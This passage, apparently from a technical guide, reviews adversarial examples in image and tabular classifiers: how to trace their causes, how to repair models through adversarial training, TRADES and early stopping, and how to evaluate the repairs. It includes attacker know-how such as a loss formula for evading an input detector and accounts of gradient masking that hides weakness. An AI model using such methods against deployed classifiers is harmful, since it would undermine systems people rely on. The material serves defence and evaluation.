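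These distances cover the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 but not the usual ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a 32-by-32 colour image can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Even with 100,000 agreeing copies, certifying that distance requires σ of about 0.46, which is nearly half the range of a pixel and would make many pictures hard to classify. For a 224-by-224 photograph and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the required ℓ2 distance is 6.1.

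*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that smoothing requires heavy computation and typically certifies distances smaller than changes that people can't see. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines proof, practical robustness and scalability. Developers of large image classifiers will therefore usually have to rely on attacks. Proof is more realistic for a small network that reads a ten-column table, provided the verifier can express which changes to a record are possible.

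## Tracing examples to a cause

Once a search has found failures, the developer must work out why they happen, because different causes need different repairs. A model may mislabel a slightly altered picture because of a fault in the software around it, a gap or error in its training data, a misleading feature it relies on, or a general sensitivity to small changes. It makes sense to check for these causes in order, because comparing two pieces of software takes minutes, while the later tests may require training new models.

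### Faults in the pipeline

The pipeline is the software that turns a file or record into the numbers that the model receives. To test it, the developer runs a failing input through both the training code and the released system's code, and compares the resulting numbers. If the model is right on the training code's output and wrong on the released code's output, the error is in the pipeline. Suppose the training code divides pixel values by 255 and the released code doesn't. A mid-grey pixel then reaches the model as 128 instead of 0.50, and correcting a line of code fixes the problem. Differences in resizing are harder to spot, because two programs can shrink a photograph to pictures that look identical but differ slightly at many pixels.

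This comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. In Hall's credit-default model, a blank repayment status had the same effect as the best status in the data, and would have done so in both versions. To find such faults, the developer can blank one field at a time, or check whether the failures share something unrelated to their content, such as a file format or image size.

### Gaps and wrong labels in the data

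A model may also fail on a kind of input because its training data included few examples of it. *Data-Centric Debugging* (Singla, Chegini and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can test for this. The method splits the failures into two sets, adds training images that resemble the first set, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy on the second set. If a lack of examples caused the failures, accuracy on the second set should improve, even though that set was not used to choose the new images.

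The researchers tried this on 160 ImageNet classes that accurate models often get wrong, using 1,031 failures to choose new images and 719 to test the result. They chose the new images from about 950,000 Flickr photographs, labelled only by search term. Accuracy on the test failures rose from 0% to 29.6%. It started at 0% only because the researchers had selected images that the model got wrong, and adding random photographs from the same classes instead raised it to 20.2%. Choosing photographs that resembled the failures therefore accounts for only about 9 points of the gain, and a developer who runs this test needs the same control.

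Wrong labels are easier to check for. The developer looks up the training images most similar to each failure and inspects their labels. If several of the dogs among them are labeled "cat", the developer corrects those labels first.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Children may be such a feature for an ImageNet classifier that labeled a tandem bicycle a tricycle because there were children in the picture. To test for a shortcut, the developer changes only the suspected feature in many inputs, in this case by pasting children into pictures of other vehicles and editing them out of pictures of tricycles. If children are the shortcut, the score for "tricycle" should rise when they are added and fall when they are removed, and pasting in another object of the same size should have less effect.

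A developer can start looking for the cause among the features that the attack changed. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that an adversarial example that changes k features identifies a set of k features whose values are enough to change the prediction. If an attack altered eight columns of a loan record, the developer can restore them one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the model still gives the wrong label. The developer can then investigate the columns that remain altered.

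For models with thousands of features, developers often use explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. These methods switch off random groups of features, record the predictions, and fit a linear formula to the results. The sign of each feature's weight shows which label the feature pushes the prediction towards.

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) checked whether such explanations match what an attack changed. They attacked seven Windows malware detectors by adding or adjusting features until the label became "benign", then used LIME to explain the new predictions. For example, if an attack changes ten features and the explanation shows that seven favour "benign", two favour "malware" and one is neutral, 70% of the changes match the result and 20% work against it.

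| Detector | Features | Samples in which most changes favoured "benign" | Average share of changes that favoured "malware" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Behaviour | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Logistic regression | Behaviour | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| Random forest | Behaviour | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| Decision tree | Behaviour | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| Extra trees | Behaviour | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Boosted trees | File contents | 95.0% | 7.5% |
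| Deep neural network | File contents | 96.7% | 4.9% |

The behaviour features record which system functions, files and code libraries a program uses when it runs. The file-content features include header fields, text strings and byte counts. Amich and Eshete report the matches for these whole feature sets, not for individual features. Across the seven detectors and a digit classifier, only 55% of samples had most of their changes match the result, and 36% of changes worked against it.

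A mismatch can mean that the attack made many useless changes or that the explanation is wrong, and both seem to have happened. When Amich and Eshete used explanations to choose which features to change, the accuracy of four of the five behaviour detectors fell to zero, so the explanations contained real information. But for the random forest, the explanations after the attack still showed 51% of these changes favouring "malware". Amich and Eshete suggest that a linear formula fits such complex models poorly. A developer should therefore treat the changes an explanation highlights as possible causes, and test each one by undoing it and running the model again.

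### General sensitivity to small changes

If these tests find nothing, and the attack succeeds on almost every input with changes that look like noise, the model is probably sensitive to small changes in general. The linear example showed how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that let them add up.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

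$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Suppose one feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first feature alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40 and an accuracy of 99%. A typical cat has the values (1, 0.1), so its weighted sum is 5, but lowering the second value by 0.13 makes the sum negative and changes the label to dog. Weights of 1 and 0.1 would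 raise the change needed to about 1 but reduce accuracy to 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes, training against an ℓ2 attacker has the same effect as adding spread to every feature. This reduces the relative weight of features that naturally vary little, like the second one here.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test their explanation on real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial examples alone:

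1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Make a small change to the image so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Record the target as the image's label. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

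The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed-rule target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower but provides stronger evidence. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, a classifier that learns from visible shapes will label real dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new classifier must have learned from the small changes, so those changes contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

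### The published replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found a weakness in the random-label version. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" can also slightly strengthen robust cat features. Since the random labels have no other connection to the visible shapes, a new classifier can learn from this signal. A linear classifier that Goh trained on only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. With the fixed-rule labels it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so this leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

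*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another objection, that the new classifier merely copies the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two have different architectures, so the new classifier can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that would fit what they had proposed.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't contain useful features. He trained ten more copies of the target classifier f from different random starting weights, and searched for a change that fooled f but none of the copies. For a target class t and correct label y, his attack minimises

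$$L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x'),y\big)$$

where the f_i are the copies. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the original classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A classifier trained on PGD examples got 23.7% of ordinary test images right, while one trained on his examples got 2.5%. The second classifier had simply learned the rule from the visible shapes, and labelled 75.9% of the test images as the rule would.

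Nakkiran also showed that training can create this sensitivity when the data have no fragile features. He generated images that were almost entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these images. But after a deep network had fitted 10,000 of them almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its label for nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Wrong labels can therefore cause general sensitivity as well as isolated errors.

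The two sides' results are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues show that ordinary attacks exploit some patterns that predict the label, and Nakkiran shows that other adversarial examples depend on quirks of one trained model. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues accepted his examples and said they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features.

### Measuring the mixture

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated both results on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed-rule labels. Training on examples built with Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

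They then measured how often an ordinary attack produces each kind. They trained four copies of the attacked model from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output f̃ on the original image x and the adversarial example x′:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance, JS, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and ρ is its average for pairs of clean images from the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the change also affects the copies, as a change to predictive features should. A result near 0 means the change exploits a quirk of the attacked model, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful PGD examples with a result below 0.10.

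| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

For the ordinary model, bugs cause most of the adversarial examples at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, since many examples probably involve both causes. The method also assumes that the copies learn much the same features as the original.

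Crawford and colleagues also describe a test for existing adversarial examples that needs no copies of the model. They applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of the examples built with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. The test works only for models trained with such changes, and their strength affects the result.

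### What theory says

Even a classifier that is right on all realistic data can have adversarial examples. Suppose the true label depends only on the sign of x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every realistic input. A classifier that uses the sign of 0.1x₁ + x₂ is always right on realistic data. But for the input (1, 0), lowering x₂ by 0.11 changes the prediction, while x₁ would have to fall by 1 to change the true label. Petersen and Zech prove that, for linear classifiers, an adversarial example exists whenever a correctly classified input is closer to the model's boundary than to the true one. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this classifier, because x₂ would still always be 0.

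Network architecture can also produce sensitivity before any training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes the label with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of weights. "Most" in the title therefore refers to untrained networks. The theorem assumes two classes, large enough images, a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes the common ReLU function, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it.

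Their proof sketch uses a continuous path along the gradient. With high probability, the score is at most a in size, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the score therefore changes it by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a$$

which is enough to reverse its sign. The required distance stays bounded as images get larger, while the length of a typical image vector grows with the square root of the number of values. The theorem doesn't give numerical constants, so nobody can compare it directly with a budget such as 8/255.

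An untrained network's adversarial examples can't come from features learned from data, which supports Nakkiran's view that adversarial examples don't require such features. But training changes the weights, so this doesn't show that trained networks must be equally vulnerable.

### From diagnosis to repair

A developer can patch a local fault by correcting the resizing code, relabeling the dog pictures, or adding pictures of tricycles without children. The developer then repeats the test that revealed the fault. General sensitivity has no single place to patch, so the developer has to change how the model is trained.

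The right change depends on which kind of sensitivity dominates. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate predictive features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training. At 8/255, robust accuracy was still below 1%.

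Filtering the data did not solve the problem either. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly features used by a robust model, and ordinary training on them gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary model. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, while adversarial training reached 61.6%, and most successful attacks at that budget again manipulated predictive features. Ordinary training found fragile patterns even in the filtered images, so the training procedure has to discourage their use.

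## Repairing the model

The simplest change to training is to add the adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training set and train the model again. This usually fixes those examples but leaves others nearby. For example, the earlier linear classifier outputs "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is positive. With the input (0.6, 0.4) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, a search finds that (0.49, 0.51) gets the label "no". If retraining on this example lowers the constant from 0.5 to 0.4, the example scores 0.05 and gets the right label, but a second search finds (0.47, 0.53), which scores −0.05. The first example doesn't show that the constant must be below 0.25 for the classifier to withstand every change within the budget.

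New failures can appear in far more directions when a network reads thousands of pixel values. Mądry and colleagues discuss an earlier defence that trained a network on adversarial examples from other, similar networks. These examples didn't adapt to the network during training, and PGD could still reliably find new examples that fooled it. A single round of retraining works better for a fault with a recognisable pattern, such as the errors on thin 6s that Defuse repaired, because the developer can supply images that cover the whole pattern.

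### Adversarial training

For each training batch, Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM examples from the current weights and averaged the loss on them with the loss on the clean images. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of up to the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%, because random changes mostly cancel out, so the network rarely trained on harmful ones.

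Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the goal as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the allowed changes δ:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several PGD steps to raise the loss on each image.
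3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Discard the altered images and go to the next batch.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" generated its adversarial training examples with 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on handwritten digits and 7 on CIFAR-10. One random start per image was enough, because each image gets a new start every time it comes up in training.

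Step 3 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is the worst case. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the worst-case image. Ordinary networks aren't smooth, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but in practice the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. A developer can recognise this failure early because accuracy on clean images stays at the level of guessing.

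Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In each epoch (a run through the whole training set), ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per image. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes eleven times as many passes. For 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 110 million passes instead of 10 million. At 10,000 passes a second, training takes about three hours instead of 17 minutes.

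### Balancing clean and robust accuracy

The method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on altered images, so the developer can't directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors under attack into inputs the model already misclassifies and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the earlier example with 95% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy, the first group is 5% of inputs and the second is 40%.

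Their method, TRADES, has a term in the loss for each part:

$$L_{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}KL\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This term penalises any change in the output, whether or not the original label was right. For the cat photograph, the clean loss is 0.42. If the attack changes the probabilities from 66%, 24% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the divergence is 0.15. The total loss is then 0.57 with β = 1 and 1.34 with β = 6, so a larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable.

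Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with inputs on a line whose correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error rate. TRADES favours the first classifier as β approaches zero and the second as β grows without limit.

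### When TRADES hides its gradients

A network can satisfy the second term of TRADES by becoming stable, or by making its gradients useless to the attack used in training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the second is common under some settings. For each setting, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. They counted a run as masked if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under the black-box Square Attack. The table shows how many of the ten runs were masked in each setting at a learning rate of 0.1.

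| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the count from ten to zero. Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs with β = 1 and none with β = 3 or 6.

In two runs with identical settings, the masked network scored 28.7% under PGD and the normal one 24.4%, so a developer who relied on PGD would have chosen the masked network. Under AutoAttack, the masked network scored 10.4% and the normal one 20.3%.

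The PGD curve can look normal throughout, but other curves reveal the fault. Accuracy on clean training images normally stays well above accuracy on the altered ones. When masking began, this gap suddenly shrank, and in some epochs the network did better on the altered images. Li and colleagues also tracked a measure of how far the attack is from converging:

$$\text{FOSC}=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\;g\rangle$$

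Here x is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k attack steps, and g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. The first term is the largest increase in the loss that the gradient predicts for any change within the budget, and the second is the increase it predicts for the change the attack has made. The result is zero if every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. A sudden rise means the attack has stopped before converging.

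Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever this measure exceeds a threshold. The noise causes large errors and therefore large weight updates, which can move the network out of the masked state. In runs that would otherwise have been masked, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs. Developers can also increase β or the batch size, and should run Square Attack on the finished model either way.

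### Stopping early

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get much worse, when training continues for a long time. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training can make a network less robust to attacks on test images, which they call robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the error rate under ten-step PGD after each epoch. The error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose gradually to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

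The same pattern appeared on other datasets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the error rose from its lowest value by about 7 points on both images of house numbers and CIFAR-100, and by 23 points on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly only made the error curve smoother.

The repair is to save the network after each epoch and keep the version with the lowest error under attack. With this change, the original PGD training matched TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4%. The TRADES figure also depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, the error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone did better than stopping early.

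The lowest errors reported here are slightly optimistic because they were selected on the test set. A developer should choose the epoch using separate validation images. With 1,000 validation images, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring epochs mean little.

### Training with one step

Training with FGSM takes only twice as many passes as ordinary training, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while remaining robust to FGSM.

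In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at ε = 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. To see how this happened, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero. The FGSM images were no longer hard for the network to classify, so it was in effect training on clean images.

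The collapse was barely visible in the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed network, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. A weak validation attack can also be misleading: accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network became vulnerable to ten-step PGD. The developer therefore needs to plot accuracy under at least ten-step PGD after every epoch. This collapse appears as a sudden fall in that curve while clean and FGSM accuracy rise, whereas robust overfitting is gradual.

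*SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies by method, such as random starting points for the attack and step sizes that adapt during training. Random starts help but don't guarantee success. In the benchmark results Pan cites, robust accuracy after random-start training still had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs on CIFAR-10.

Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which moves only 0.05% of the way toward the current weights after each batch and so is slow to follow a sudden drift. If validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. Accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it fell by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of collapsing runs. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and by then the average was no longer robust enough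 to restore the network.

Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The results with resets were close to those of multi-step training with averaged weights, and training took 1.05 hours instead of about 2. Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets depend on two extra loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and altered images close together. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting to it doesn't help.

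### Adding generated images

Another response to robust overfitting is to train the network on more images. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, extra unlabelled images were the only addition that could improve on early stopping, although the results varied greatly from one epoch to the next. Image generators can now supply almost unlimited images. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report that the largest CIFAR-10 training run they reviewed used 300 million different images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

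Every generated image has to be attacked again each time it is used, so the amount of computation grows quickly. The labels also need checking, because Nakkiran's experiment showed that wrong labels can make a network sensitive to small changes. If the added images help, the training curves should show validation error under attack rising later or less. If that error is high from the start and training error is high too, the network is probably too small, and more images won't help much.

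### Editing a trained network

If retraining is too expensive or the developer no longer has the data, the developer can edit some models directly. Hall and Burt point out that a person can read a decision tree, or a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and change the part that causes the fault. A deep network has no such readable parts, so the developer first has to work out which neurons to edit.

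Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, do this by comparing a network's activations on clean and adversarial inputs. They train a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and use an explanation method to find the neurons that matter most to its decision. If a neuron is active only on adversarial inputs, DeepProv sets its output to zero. For other selected neurons, it moves the activation a towards a typical value r from clean inputs:

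$$a' = a-\alpha\,(a-r)$$

The best results came from α = 1, which replaces the activation with r. The weights don't change. DeepProv ranks the possible edits by the gain in accuracy under attack minus the loss in clean accuracy, and keeps those that improve the total. The table shows some of the results for edits chosen and tested with the same attack. The image attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

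| Model and attack | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, PGD | 3.5%, 74.6% | 97.7%, 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD | 3.1%, 63.3% | 87.9%, 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack | 4.1%, 37.6% | 87.9%, 85.2% |
| Malware detector using behaviour, added features | 52.6%, 87.9% | 95.4%, 95.0% |
| Malware detector using file contents, added features | 0.05%, 84.3% | 94.9%, 94.6% |

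These are large gains for a method that needs no retraining, but the edits can be specific to one attack. When Ben Hmida and colleagues chose edits for the digit network using Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, the edited network's accuracy under ordinary PGD was only 6.2%. The ResNet-18 results also depend on a separate detector that triggers the edits. The main experiments don't include an attack designed to evade both the detector and the edits, so they don't measure how well the repaired network would withstand an attacker who knows about both.

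### Rules on inputs and outputs

A rule can block a known fault without changing the model. Hall and Burt recommend integrity constraints on incoming data and "model assertions", which are business rules that check or override predictions. Both suit the faults Hall found in the credit-default model. An input rule could reject a blank repayment status or a value such as 6.27 months. An output rule could send a case to a human reviewer when the model predicts a high risk of default even though the customer's latest payment exceeds the credit limit.

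Rules are easy to test and explain, but they cover only the cases the developer thought of. If the limit is 40,000 Taiwan dollars, the output rule doesn't apply to a customer who pays 39,999, even though the model's prediction is probably just as wrong. The model also still relies too heavily on the latest repayment status, which is the underlying fault. Rules therefore work best for inputs that are always invalid, such as impossible values or PDF objects that no reader would display.

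### Detectors of odd inputs

A detector is more general than a rule. It gives each input a score for how unusual it looks, and the system rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. For example, Hall and Burt suggest an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each input and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. They also suggest comparing the model's predictions with those of a simpler, trusted model.

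Detectors can catch accidental errors and careless attackers. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search:

$$\max_{x'}\;L\big(f(x'),y\big)-c\,\max\big(0,\;d(x')-\tau\big)$$

Here d is the detector's score, τ is its threshold, and c sets how heavily the search penalises inputs that the detector would reject. Once the score is below the threshold, the penalty is zero and the search optimises only against the classifier. If the detector hides its gradients, the attacker can use a black-box search or a different loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the noise-based detector. Rice and colleagues list several earlier detectors that also failed against stronger attacks.

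False alarms are a problem even without adaptive attackers. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 900 attacks and 9,990 ordinary inputs, so only about 8% of the rejected inputs are attacks. A detector can be a useful extra safeguard if people can review what it rejects, but the developer should not count it as a repair of the classifier.

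### Robustness without adversarial examples

Habibi and colleagues try to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training by changing the network itself. In their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, each unit holds a direction instead of a single number, and neighbouring units repeatedly pull each other's directions closer together. This is meant to make a small disturbance to a few units fade as their neighbours pull them back. The network first learns to predict features of one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the labels in the ordinary way.

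On CIFAR-10, they report a clean accuracy of 86.8% and a robust accuracy of 76.6% at 8/255. Training took about 358 times less computation than training a leading adversarially trained model. Because each run of the network starts from a random state, they tested it with AutoAttack's version for random models, which averages gradients over 20 draws. This version runs two forms of Auto-PGD and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately, and accuracy under that attack was 81.8%.

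Another test by Habibi and colleagues casts doubt on their robust accuracy figure. PGD examples from an unrelated ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.6%, which is lower than under the white-box attack. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy, but only 45.8% against direct PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure. Robust accuracy is already at most about 70.6%, and probably lower, because the white-box attacks are likely to break some images that survive the transfer attack.

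The result is also very sensitive to the design. Giving each unit's direction four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. A version without the random starting state scored 76.8% in the same test, so randomness doesn't explain the apparent robustness. That version would be a good target for the full AutoAttack and for an attack designed around the repeated updates. Until someone runs those tests, the method is a promising experiment and not a replacement for adversarial training.

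### Choosing a repair

Local faults need only the direct corrections described earlier, plus an input rule for values that can never be valid. If the model is broadly sensitive to small input changes and attackers are likely, multi-step adversarial training with early stopping is the best-supported choice. TRADES is useful if the developer wants to control the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. One-step training is reasonable when compute is limited, provided the developer checks PGD accuracy after every epoch. Editing the network makes sense mainly when retraining is impossible, and a detector should only supplement another repair.

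After any of these repairs, the developer has to repeat the whole search on the complete repaired system, including its rules and detectors. The old adversarial examples are worth keeping as a quick check, because a model that still fails on them is not repaired. Passing that check proves little, since the linear classifier passed it and then failed 0.02 further away. The new search should start from the current model and include a black-box attack, in case the repair has hidden the gradients. The developer should also rerun the ordinary tests, because a repair can introduce new mistakes, as Defuse did on traffic signs. Hall and Burt recommend continuing to check at regular intervals after release, since the data a model receives can change.

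## How much robustness the repair buys against the same attack

The most direct measure of a repair is how much it raises robust accuracy under the kind of attack the model trained against, with the same norm and budget. The RobustBench leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

### Robust accuracy over time

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a page of benchmark results, lists an undefended ResNet that AutoAttack fooled on every image.

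The table shows some of the main steps since then. The 2019 score comes from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 scores and reports the first of the two 2024 records.

| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
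|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images and a large network | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's architecture | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Better balance between network size and data, and more compute | 73.7% |
| 2024 | An edit to the finished network | 75.3% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.7% for the 2019 model to 93.6% for the latest. The 75.3% model still ranked first when Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models in July 2026, and no model on the list was newer than 2024. Habibi and colleagues reported a higher figure for their oscillating network, but it did not hold under their own transfer attack.

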